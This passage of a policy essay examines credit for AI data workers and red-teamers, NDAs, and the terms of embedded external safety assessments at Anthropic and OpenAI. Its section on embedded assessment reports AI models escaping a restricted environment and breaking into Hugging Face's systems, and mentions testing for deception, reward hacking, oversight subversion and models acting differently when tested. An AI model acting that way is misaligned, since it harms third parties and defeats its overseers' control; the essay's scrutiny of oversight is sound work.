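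Recognition also matters apart from money. Pidoux and colleagues draw on the philosopher Axel Honneth, who argues that people's self-worth depends partly on the esteem they receive for their work. The African moderators who helped write the paper object to the conditions, not to moderation itself, and want employers to treat it as skilled work. The researchers worry that even sympathetic descriptions of moderators as "invisible" or an "underclass" can undermine their claim to professional status.

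Being named in a developer's document can give a critic standing. Nathan Labenz, one of the red-teamers on the GPT-4 list, said publicly in November 2023 that OpenAI had dropped him from the programme after he took his concerns about the model to a board member. Readers had only his word for the dispute, but they could confirm from OpenAI's document that he had tested the model.

Crediting 30,000 raters by name would not help anyone find out why a chatbot gave bad medical advice. For that, the developer needs an internal record that links each judgement to a batch, a set of instructions and a worker's code number. Naming the vendor would help outsiders more. Suppose two developers buy ratings from the same vendor, whose instructions reward reassuring answers about chest pain. Both chatbots may then learn to give such answers. If both model cards named the vendor, a researcher who found the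 problem in one chatbot would know to look for it in the other.

Non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) make it hard to credit outside workers. A broad NDA bars workers from saying which company's model they worked on, and sometimes from naming the project. Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, found that moderators in Kenya and Nigeria had signed particularly restrictive NDAs without receiving a copy, and that their employment contracts did not describe the work. The moderators therefore could not reread the terms that bound them or use their contracts to show a future employer what they had done.

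The researchers recovered some of these documents through European data protection law, which entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, normally within a month. The law can apply to workers in Africa when their data passes through Europe. The study covers only four cases, so it shows that the method can work but not how common such contracts are. Data workers and red-teamers interviewed elsewhere describe similar fears about speaking out.

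Developers have legitimate reasons for confidentiality, since a red-teamer may know an attack that still works and a rater may see a model months before its release. But an NDA could protect that information and still let workers state their role, when they did the work and, after release, the name of the model. OpenAI allowed roughly this for the people on its GPT-4 list.

### Moderators as authors

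Five members of the African Content Moderators Union are co-authors, rather than just names in an acknowledgement, on both the map of African data labour and the audit of contracts, which appeared at FAccT 2026, a leading conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They are Sonia Kgomo, Kauna Ibrahim Malgwi, Richard Mwaura Mathenge, Mophat Okinyi and James Oyange.

The five moderators from the union who are named as authors met the academics online every week for seven months. They collected information about outsourcing firms from their own knowledge and experience, and their accounts of the work supplied the themes for the questionnaire. The union and the academics' organisation, PersonalData.IO, agreed on how to divide the outside funding. Both papers list the academics first and then the five union members in alphabetical order, which avoids ranking the moderators against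 each other but keeps the usual academic hierarchy.

Authorship also made the union members' interests visible. Pidoux and colleagues state where each member worked and when, and report their belief that the companies ended their contracts in retaliation for their advocacy. Readers can therefore allow for bias, which would be harder with an anonymous informant. The authors are also open about the questionnaire serving the union's organising goals, which is a reason for caution about its results.

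All five had left the outsourcing firms, and someone who still depended on a moderation contract would risk more by signing such a paper. Their authorship also credits them only for their research, not for the posts and videos they reviewed for Facebook and TikTok or the labelling Okinyi did at Sama.

### The case against names

Harassment is the most serious objection to naming moderators, and a 2017 case shows why no developer should publish their names by default. The Guardian reported that year that a software fault had exposed the profiles of more than 1,000 Facebook moderators to administrators of groups from which the moderators had removed people for breaking the rules. Facebook considered six moderators to be at high risk because the groups had suspected links to terrorism, and one of the six left Ireland and went into hiding.

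An opt-in list largely meets this objection, provided that people can use a pseudonym and that nobody treats a missing name as suspicious. It works less well where a manager can pressure workers to sign up, or where publishing a person's name would endanger their family. A private certificate is safer. The vendor would confirm the worker's role, dates and hours, and the worker would decide who sees it. This would be enough for a job application, but it offers no public recognition.

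Security is a stronger reason to withhold some people's names than others'. It is a very weak reason for a rater who compares holiday itineraries, but someone who has found a way to extract weapons instructions from a model could attract criminals or foreign intelligence services, at least until the developer fixes the fault. A role scheme can reduce that risk by describing the work broadly, for example as "biological safety testing", and the developer can delay publication until the fault is fixed.

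Contributors may also fear that a developer will use their names to make a product look safe. OpenAI's disclaimer above the list of names for GPT-4 partly addresses this, but many people who see an impressive list will not read the disclaimer. The Contributor Roles Taxonomy, which many scientific journals use, divides research into 14 roles, including data curation, investigation and validation. In a system card, "validation" would add to the problem because it sounds like approval. "Attempted to break the model's safeguards" is harder to misread. Red-teamers should also see the relevant passage before they consent to being named, because someone who agrees in October may change their mind on seeing how the November card presents the results. METR had that opportunity for Mythos 5.2, and there is no obvious reason why individuals could not have it too.

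Nobody can rank thousands of tiny contributions fairly, but a list of contributors does not need a ranking. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 credits more than 3,000 people as authors. Galaxy Zoo, a project in which the public classified pictures of galaxies, individually acknowledged more than 100,000 volunteers on a web page. Listing roles helps to distinguish rubric writers from red-teamers, and a minimum number of hours would exclude people who tried one task and left. It is harder to make the credit useful to each worker. One name among 30,000 would impress few people, so most data workers would probably gain more from a certificate than from a place on the list.

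These objections give a developer little reason to withhold the vendor's name, the range of pay or the countries where people work. Publishing those facts does not expose an individual, imply anyone's endorsement or require any ranking. It could help a competitor find a good supplier or an attacker choose a target, and Mercor's security breach shows that the second risk is real. But the press has already named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as Mercor's customers, so leaving Mercor's name out of a system card protects very little.

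## What agreements with outside assessors allow them to see and publish

An outside assessor can test only what a developer lets it see and publish only what its contract allows. Until 2026, most assessors received a nearly finished model for a short time and sent it questions over the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun to bring assessors' staff into their offices, an arrangement known as embedded assessment. These assessors see much more than earlier ones did, and the main argument now is over how much they may tell the public.

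### From the finished model to the developer's offices

*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out OpenAI's earlier terms for outside assessors. Assessors signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved what they published, checking for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offered all of them payment, in money or free use of its models, though some declined it. OpenAI promised never to make payment depend on the results.

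The contract excerpts in the appendix define confidential information broadly enough to include unreleased models and their outputs, the assessor's own work for OpenAI, and the terms of the agreement itself. An assessor that felt unduly restricted therefore needed permission even to describe the restriction. OpenAI approved reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular, but readers could not know what it had turned down.

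Assessors also complained about the timing of tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the final model is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a developer is using a model internally, long before release. Safety also depends heavily on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers everything the model does. Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

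An incident in July 2026 illustrates the first reason. During internal testing, OpenAI's models escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An assessor who waited for the release version would have started work after the break-in.

Two small trials preceded the current agreements. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 examining how the company monitors its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI, instead of the planned two, investigating what the models had done. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure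 data.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving an outside team "ongoing access", desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Neither company had yet worked out what these outsiders would be allowed to do with what they learned.

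### What a contract has to settle

Access means what the assessor can use, including models, internal records, computer systems and conversations with staff. Scope means the question the assessor is asked to answer. An assessor might have broad access but a narrow scope, with every record of one training run and no right to ask about the next one.

Payment includes fees and benefits in kind, such as free computing. Staff approval is the developer's right to vet the people the assessor sends and to refuse some of them. This right can serve purposes other than keeping out critics. Charnock and colleagues point out that even the International Atomic Energy Agency needs a state's consent to each nuclear inspector, partly to protect industrial secrets.

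A redaction right lets the developer remove information from a report, while a veto lets it block the whole report. An attestation is a formal statement by the developer confirming what an employee told the assessor. Escalation lets an assessor take a dispute or a serious finding to someone more senior, such as a board committee.

A cooling-off period stops an assessor's staff from taking certain jobs for a while after the work ends. A ban on jobs at the developer removes a reason to go easy on a possible future employer, while a ban on jobs at competitors protects the developer's secrets. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised.

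### The agreements of autumn 2026

On September 18, Anthropic announced its arrangement with the consultancy Accenture in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). On October 15, it announced its agreement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI announced four pilots on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

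| Agreement | Size and length | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people, with ongoing access promised | Risks from Anthropic's models, including AI that speeds up AI research | Employee-like access; METR publishes its results; Anthropic has no veto but can redact non-public information |
| Anthropic and Accenture | Each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years | Attacks on models, alignment and safeguards | Access comparable to an employee's; Anthropic pays; no standard yet for reporting |
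| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether OpenAI would notice | Limited access, including unreleased models; two public reports; OpenAI can request redactions; attestation for what employees say |
| OpenAI and METR | Two assessments, the second agreed only in preliminary form | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; monitoring | Model versions and records from that run; METR sets its own priorities within agreed limits |
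| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No payment; OpenAI can request redactions; nothing published on internal-only models |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Researchers placed inside OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish some |

These are large increases over the early trials. If Apollo Research's six people work full time for four months, they will do 24 months of work in total, more than thirty times as much as METR's employee did at Anthropic in March.

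The METR agreement with Anthropic comes closest to what the chief executives promised. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the six METR evaluators have access comparable to an employee's and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. OpenAI's pilots all cover narrower subjects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI's choice of assessors and considered the investigations valuable, but argued that the pilots do not meet Altman's commitment. He noted that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling a pledge to the White House and did not mention Altman's commitment.

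Goodfire's work is different because its main readers will be the OpenAI researchers who can use its findings to fix problems. Mowshowitz thought it looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but it is awkward for a company that might one day sell itself to OpenAI to criticise OpenAI. This matters less if the aim is to help OpenAI find faults than if it is to reassure the public.

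Accenture's position is also awkward because, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, it is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly, though it said in its announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, which do not yet exist.

There is still a respectable case for Accenture, because it could afford to lose the contract much more easily than a small nonprofit could. Its annual revenue is around $70 billion. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture in fees, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of its revenue. The more serious worry is the rest of the relationship, since Accenture advises other businesses on how to use AI and would find it embarrassing to report that a product it relies on and helps clients deploy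 was unsafe.

### Six weeks at OpenAI

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December 2026 and judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", which means getting a high score without doing the task properly.

OpenAI will give Transluce access to a few models, including at least one it uses only internally, and to the models' raw reasoning. Transluce can also see selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe. Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason to refuse only when it is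 willing to have its explanation published.

Transluce and its staff accept no payment. OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace. It must also approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The conflict-of-interest screening deserves the most scrutiny, because a developer could describe a person's past criticism of the company as a conflict.

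Transluce has editorial control of the report, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. The complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests miss the same kind of deception in two models, one sold to the public and one used only internally, it could publish the finding about the public model, subject to redactions. The finding about the internal model would go to the committee and to nobody outside OpenAI. Yet the internal model may well be more capable, and the case for embedded assessment rests largely on risks that arise before release.

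It is unclear what happens if OpenAI later releases the second model. Under OpenAI's 2025 contracts, the test was whether a model was public when the assessor wanted to publish. If the same rule applied here, Transluce could report the finding after the release, but only for the version that OpenAI released. If OpenAI never released a model, findings about it would remain unpublished.

Transluce first takes any objection to a redaction or a refusal of access to its contact at OpenAI. It can then escalate the dispute to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, or raise a concern with the committee directly. This is a better process than METR apparently had in its first trial at Anthropic, where Charnock and colleagues found no formal escalation procedure in METR's public report. But everyone Transluce can appeal to is at OpenAI or on its foundation's board, and there is no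 outside arbitrator. Transluce's strongest recourse is its right to tell the public when OpenAI's restrictions have meaningfully affected its conclusions.

Transluce rejects the description of its access as "employee-like". It calls the pilot a first step, and the two organisations plan to follow it in early 2027 with a fuller assessment based on broader access. A short trial is a sensible start when neither side has done this before, but it would not be enough on its own.

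### The dispute over publication

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said a few days later that they should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), published on October 13, cited two people familiar with the private negotiations who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

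The same people said the companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would carry proprietary information to rivals. Measures under discussion included having the developer's employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

The second fear is reasonable, since METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If a ban applied to individuals, METR would only have to send different people to each company. Banning whole organisations would do much more damage, because few can do this work. Charnock and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be free to leave for a competitor. An assessor bound by a strict enough cooling-off period could therefore pose a smaller risk in this respect than an employee.

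Trade secrets are harder to deal with. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what its developer regards as crucial intellectual property. Two reviews that METR published sixteen days apart show how much difference this makes.

The earlier review, on October 20, was *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based only on an internal Anthropic report. The reviewers' agreement predated the October announcement and allowed Anthropic to veto the review or redact any part of it, though Anthropic redacted nothing.

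METR saw far more for the later one, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

Anthropic redacted nothing when it had more legal control, and a great deal when METR had seen more. The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness, because an assessor that learns nothing secret has nothing to remove. The public probably learned more from the November report than from the October one, even with most of the November report's best evidence missing. But readers had to take much more of the November report on trust.

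Anthropic said the purpose was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a stronger reason than ordinary commercial secrecy, because METR was examining how far AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, and a full account might have shown competitors how to speed up theirs. Anyone who thinks AI development is already dangerously fast has a reason to want those details kept private, even if they don't care about Anthropic's profits.

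Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues the other side. She says that the science of how people might lose control of AI is at an early stage, and that companies do not make standard, structured claims that an auditor could simply confirm or reject. Assessors therefore have to rely on judgement, and nobody can develop good standards from judgements whose basis is hidden.

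METR's own report supports her on this point. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Other experts might have read it differently. The public loses much less from redaction when an assessor is only checking whether a company kept a clear promise.

METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended heavily on what was missing. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It used the same right in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day. METR noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed. Even so, this is much better than a contract whose terms are confidential, because readers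 can at least see where information is missing.

The companies also accept some limits on what they can remove. Amodei proposed that a developer could redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI has a similar rule. The rule is good but hard to enforce, because the same sentence can be both embarrassing and sensitive. For example, publishing a finding that a company's monitoring misses a certain kind of activity would make the company look bad and could also help an attacker.

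Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants assessors to give the company time to fix a problem before they publish it. Security researchers often give software companies a similar period. The reason for secrecy ends when the company fixes the fault, so these redactions should have an expiry date. This is only a partial solution, because a secret about how to train models faster has no similar end point.

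### What employees may tell an assessor

Documents rarely record everything that matters about how a company works. An engineer may know, for example, that a safeguard fails on busy days or that nobody reads a certain alert. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend that assessors interview staff, attend meetings and have access to internal messages, but they warn that staff may censor themselves when an assessor is present.

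OpenAI's pilots give outside assessors limited access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could see OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work. Apollo Research can speak to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

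OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. That answers the practical objection, but it will not reassure an employee who wants to raise a concern discreetly, because the procedure begins with telling the company.

Under Apollo Research's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, it cannot publish information based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI attests to it or if Apollo can confirm the gap from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines and Apollo has no access to the logs, Apollo cannot publish what the engineer said, but it can report that OpenAI declined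 an attestation and explain how that limits its conclusions.

There is a fair argument for this rule. Employees misremember things, know only part of the story and sometimes hold grudges, so their casual remarks should not be published as findings without a check. The weakness is that the company whose conduct is in question does the checking. An assessor with wide access to records can usually find its own proof, so attestation restricts assessors most when their access is narrow.

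What staff feel able to say also depends on what has happened to their colleagues. OpenAI has dismissed three researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information with METR. The accusation does not prove misconduct. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, and METR's public purpose does not give every OpenAI employee permission to pass it documents. But employees who hear of the dismissals may decide it is safest to tell METR nothing, because they find it hard to know which conversations are authorised and which could get them dismissed.

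A clear written rule would help both sides. It could list the subjects that staff may discuss with an embedded assessor, protect staff from being penalised for honest answers within those limits, and specify whom to ask when unsure. Charnock and colleagues also recommend that agreements explicitly preserve any legal whistleblowing rights and protect assessors who report findings through the agreed process. OpenAI's list of approved contacts gives some protection of this kind to the people on it, but less to others.

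### The AEF-1 conditions

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which represents assessors, sets out minimum operating conditions for outside assessments. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Forum's position is that assessors should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, avoid significant commercial ties with the developers they assess, and refuse any payment or other reward that depends on the result.

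The last condition is the easiest to meet, since OpenAI already promised in 2025 not to link payment to results. It also achieves the least, because a developer can still choose a more lenient assessor next time.

The condition on commercial ties is more demanding. Transluce easily meets it because it takes no money from OpenAI for the pilot. Accenture would struggle to meet it because it uses Claude Code, and Goodfire's position depends on whether a takeover offer it refused still counts as a tie. Editorial control is harder to judge. Transluce writes its own report and decides what to conclude, but OpenAI can ask it to remove evidence, and the agreement rules out one subject entirely. People could reasonably disagree about whether Transluce has full editorial control with these exceptions.

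Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to document its working conditions in its final report. This may be the standard's most useful function. If every assessor described its access, payment and restrictions under the same headings, readers could compare a report on OpenAI with one on Anthropic and see which team had more freedom to investigate. Apollo Research also negotiated the right to explain its conditions and limitations publicly, and calls this "meta-transparency".

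Charnock and colleagues want more than a minimum standard. They want assessors to have the same access as the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, to be present continuously, and to publish detailed reports at least every quarter. They also want developers to give reasons whenever they refuse a request for information. By contrast, an agreement lasting only six weeks could meet the Forum's conditions on independence.

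Continuous presence can weaken assessors' independence, because people who share an office for a year tend to become friends. Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues who are not embedded should periodically review the findings. Rotating the embedded assessors would also help, but each new one would need time to learn the developer's systems.

### Is METR independent enough?

METR does more outside assessment than anyone else, so doubts about METR affect the practice as a whole. In September 2026 the writer SE Gyges questioned its independence, citing its social ties to the companies, its funders' holdings, and its staffing.

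METR could still have conflicts of interest even though it refuses fees. It depends on donors, and a donor who owns part of an AI company could lose money if a harsh report lowered the company's value. Friends and former colleagues may find it unpleasant to accuse one another of carelessness. A researcher who hopes to work at Anthropic one day has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, but in the donor's case the shares belong to the evaluator's funder.

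Few people understand these systems well, and many of them have worked at a large developer. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, is a former OpenAI researcher. Charnock and colleagues think a ban on anyone with past connections would be impractical and undesirable, and recommend disclosing and managing conflicts of interest instead. They are probably right for now. An assessor with no ties to the industry might also not know where to look. One of the weaknesses METR found at Anthropic in March was, in its words, "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's systems.

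Social ties can also bias an assessor in the other direction. Many people join safety organisations because they already believe that advanced AI is very dangerous, and their friends are likely to believe it too. A developer could complain that such an assessor tends to see danger in ambiguous evidence. The remedy in both cases is to let people with different views examine the evidence, which heavy redaction prevents.

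METR's published work helps somewhat in judging the criticism. In November it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models might have crossed one of its own warning thresholds, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low. It also told readers how much evidence Anthropic had removed. An assessor that only wanted to please Anthropic would have done neither. METR could still have a milder bias, because nobody outside can tell whether an assessor with no relationship to Anthropic would have written something harsher with the same access.

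METR already reports the redaction terms of each assessment. Readers could weigh the remaining doubts more easily if they could also see its large donors' holdings in AI companies, the past employers of the people on each team, and any close personal ties those people have to the developer. Publishing personal ties intrudes on people's privacy, so an independent board might hold that information and remove anyone with a serious conflict. A second assessor with different funders could also check the same evidence. Anthropic has started to make this possible by engaging SecureBio and Accenture and by talking to other organisations, including Hugging Face, but assessors working on separate questions cannot check one another's work.

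## What data workers and red-teamers say in interviews

METR can publish a list of the evidence that Anthropic removed from its report, but data workers seldom have any comparable right. "I cannot share anything with my family," a young Kenyan labeller told the human rights organisation Equidem, because he had signed a non-disclosure agreement. *How NDAs Became the AI Industry's Tool for Surveillance and Silence* (Shivakumar and Silliman Bhattacharjee, 2025) gives him the pseudonym Onyango and reports that he did subcontracted work for Meta and OpenAI. Much of what outsiders know about data workers' working days comes from interviews like his, because system cards and contracts do not describe them.

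### Who agreed to talk

Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025) draws on interviews with 113 content moderators and data labellers. Some sources give the figure as 116, which is the total number of people Equidem engaged with. The interviews took place between August and October 2024, according to Altiorem's summary of the report, *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*. Forty-two of the interviewees worked for outsourcing firms that served Meta, 24 for firms that served ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and 17 for firms that served OpenAI.

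Aapti Institute's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026) is the first of three reports for GIZ, the German government's development agency. Aapti mostly interviewed people who study or organise data workers, though some had done the work themselves. The Data Workers' Inquiry, an international research project, pays data workers to investigate their own workplaces. Each worker spends two to four months on an inquiry and chooses how to publish it, for example as a report, comic, film or podcast. The main source on red-teamers is *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), which is based on interviews with people working in China.

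| Study | Whose accounts | How the researchers found them | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equidem | 113 moderators and labellers | Approached hundreds of workers | Colombia, Ghana, Kenya, the Philippines |
| Aapti Institute | 38 experts, plus three group consultations | Earlier research, recommendations, own networks | Africa, South Asia, South-East Asia |
| Data Workers' Inquiry | 19 workers reporting on their workplaces | Unions, works councils, advocacy groups | Brazil, France, Germany, Kenya, Syria, Venezuela |
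| Pidoux and colleagues | 81 questionnaires, plus union members' accounts | A union's network | Mostly Kenya |
| Ren and colleagues | 17 red-teamers and people close to the work | Social media, then participants' contacts | China |

The four studies of data workers share more people and material than the table shows. Four of the five union members who co-wrote the map of African data labour (Malgwi, Mathenge, Okinyi and Oyange) also made inquiries for the Data Workers' Inquiry. Malgwi and Okinyi were among Aapti's experts too, and Aapti took much of its material on targets from Equidem. If all four studies report the same problem at Sama, they should count as closer to two independent sources than four.

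Recruiting through unions also favours dissatisfied workers, since people often join a union because something has gone wrong at work. Of the 81 people who answered the questionnaire that Pidoux and colleagues designed, 67 were unemployed at the time. Former workers can speak more freely than current ones, but they may be angry about how the job ended, and conditions may have changed since they left.

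Other people stay out of the studies because they fear reprisal. Shivakumar and Silliman Bhattacharjee report that 75 of the 105 workers Equidem approached in Colombia declined to speak, as did 68 of 110 in Kenya. Organisers and union leaders blamed NDAs. That probably explains many of the refusals, but some workers may have been busy, or content with their jobs and uninterested in a study of abuses.

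Percentages are almost meaningless when so many people refuse. Suppose 27 of the 30 Colombians who did not refuse reported a problem. The true share among all 105 could be as low as 26 percent, if nobody who refused had the problem, or as high as 97 percent, if they all did.

*Data Work in Egypt* (2026) draws on small focus groups and on the WhatsApp, Facebook, Telegram and Messenger groups where Egyptian data workers talk to one another. Following these online groups partly solves the problem of reaching people who would never answer an invitation to an interview. But people also use such groups to complain, so the posts may overrepresent grievances.

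Interviews are much better at showing how a problem arises than how common it is. A few credible, detailed accounts can be enough to show how it arises, and they may be the only evidence where an NDA covers the whole job.

### Not knowing the client or the purpose

At Aapti's consultation on Africa, participants said that labellers draw shapes around objects in images without learning what the dataset is for. This affects both the workers and the quality of their work. For example, a labeller who thinks the client wants to count vehicles may reasonably leave out a child half hidden behind a parked van, but would take care over the child if they knew the images would train a self-driving car.

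Workers also need to know what a task is for to decide whether to take part. Clara and B, two workers in France, made a comic for the Data Workers' Inquiry about their time as human chatbots for Scale AI. Michael Geoffrey Asia's inquiry in Kenya is about intimate conversations in which users think they are talking to a machine. James Oyange investigated how companies collect images of workers' bodies, including their feet. Someone might agree to send a picture of their feet to a shoe company but not to a firm that identifies people by how they walk.

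The chain of subcontractors makes it harder for workers to ask questions. The same African participants said that workers often could not tell who was responsible for their wages, complaints or mental health care. Developers have a legitimate reason to hide their names, since a rival could learn a lot from knowing which skills OpenAI, for example, was buying in a given month. But a vendor could withhold the client's name and still explain what the data is for and who might see it.

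### Grades and sudden endings

A moderator in Colombia told Equidem that he had to get through 700 to 1,000 cases in a normal shift, at an average of 7 to 12 seconds each. Eiffel Abedin, an Equidem investigator, quotes him in IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* (2025). These numbers don't fit together very well, since even 1,000 cases at 12 seconds each would take only three hours and twenty minutes. The time per case may apply only to some queues, or it may cover the decision but not the waiting and paperwork around it. He may well have been under severe pressure either way, but only the vendor's logs could show how much.

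Moderators have to be accurate as well as fast. Aapti reports that they often have to keep their accuracy at 98 or 99 percent, which usually means agreeing with whoever checks their decisions. This can feel arbitrary, because a careful moderator can miss the target when the rules are vague. Suppose a moderator reviews 700 cases and the rules are ambiguous in 35 of them. If the moderator gets every clear case right and agrees with the checker on half of the ambiguous ones, the other 17 or 18 will count as errors and the score will be about 97.5 percent.

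Vendors have to grade workers' output, because careless ratings make the developer's model worse. In the interviews, workers mostly complain that they cannot see how the grading works or challenge the result. A Colombian moderator quoted in UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* said that the quality standard "changes every month" and that managers always took away the bonuses. Bonuses made up most of the pay for some of the workers Equidem interviewed. In the Philippines, Equidem found that whole teams lost days off because one member had missed a target.

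Supervisors work under targets too. One participant in the African mapping project, a manager whom Pidoux and colleagues call M, had to make sure the team met a quota of 50 tasks a day, and did so by putting direct pressure on subordinates. M had an hour of breaks a day, while a moderator called S described breaks of no more than five minutes.

Of the 63 people who answered the questionnaire's challenges section, 40 reported unclear expectations and 47 reported that contracts ended suddenly. Short contracts partly explain the sudden endings. Of the 63 people who gave their contract length, 15 had contracts of less than three months, and 14 of those 15 had worked for Sama. Many Sama workers had their contracts renewed three or more times, so the company may have needed them for much longer than it was willing to promise.

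Platforms can end a worker's job without speaking to them. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a rater who compared two models' answers for Outlier said that a first payment of about $5 never arrived. The rater kept working and earned another $20 to $30, then received an email saying that the account was suspended for breaking company policy. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but did not answer its specific questions.

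The most disputed case is Remotasks, which closed the accounts of thousands of African workers in March 2024, according to Mophat Okinyi's inquiry. Kenyan labellers told the news agency AFP that they lost access without receiving money they were owed. The parent company, Scale AI, told AFP that it had closed accounts for breaches of its rules and had paid for all completed tasks (Rojas, 2025, *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*). Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as a completed task, since workers may include tasks that they submitted but the platform rejected, while the company may not.

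### When an instruction is wrong

A Kenyan labeller told Equidem that there was no clear way to resolve a dispute with management and that the only option was to talk to the supervisor, "which has not been effective". Aapti likewise reports that complaints pass through several layers of managers and often get no further. One participant in Aapti's consultations said that workers in the Philippines flag unethical requests to each other on social media and work out a response themselves.

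Most of these people were talking about how their employers treated them. A worker who fails to get a wage corrected might still get a rating instruction corrected, since the client may reject bad data and vendors therefore have a commercial reason to listen. But someone on a short contract, whose score depends on following the instructions, takes a risk by saying that the instructions are wrong. A worker who does not know who the client is can raise the problem only with the vendor.

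The clearest description of an instruction that shapes a system comes from a red-teamer in China, interviewed by Ren and colleagues. He worked on a social media platform's AI system that wrote comments under users' posts. His team received a list of banned keywords and checked that the system did not use them. He said the team's discussions were "limited to the assigned keywords". An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand terms.

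Suppose the list for the comment system includes the word "suicide". A user writes about losing a friend, and the system drafts a comment that uses the word and gives a helpline number. The tester marks the comment as a failure, as the instructions require. Engineers then retrain the model with this comment as an example of what to avoid and "Stay strong!" as an example of what to write. After enough such examples, the system may stop offering helplines as well as avoiding the word. A comment that mocks the dead friend still passes the test if it contains no listed word.

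The tester might notice the mistake immediately. But if the team discusses only its assigned keywords, the tester would have no obvious occasion to mention it, and the engineers would see only a failure they had fixed.

### Red-teamers' standing inside companies

Of the 17 people in Ren and colleagues' study, only two worked for outsourcing firms, and one was an outside expert. The others were mostly company employees and university researchers. The study is therefore better evidence about how companies treat red-teaming in general than about outside labour.

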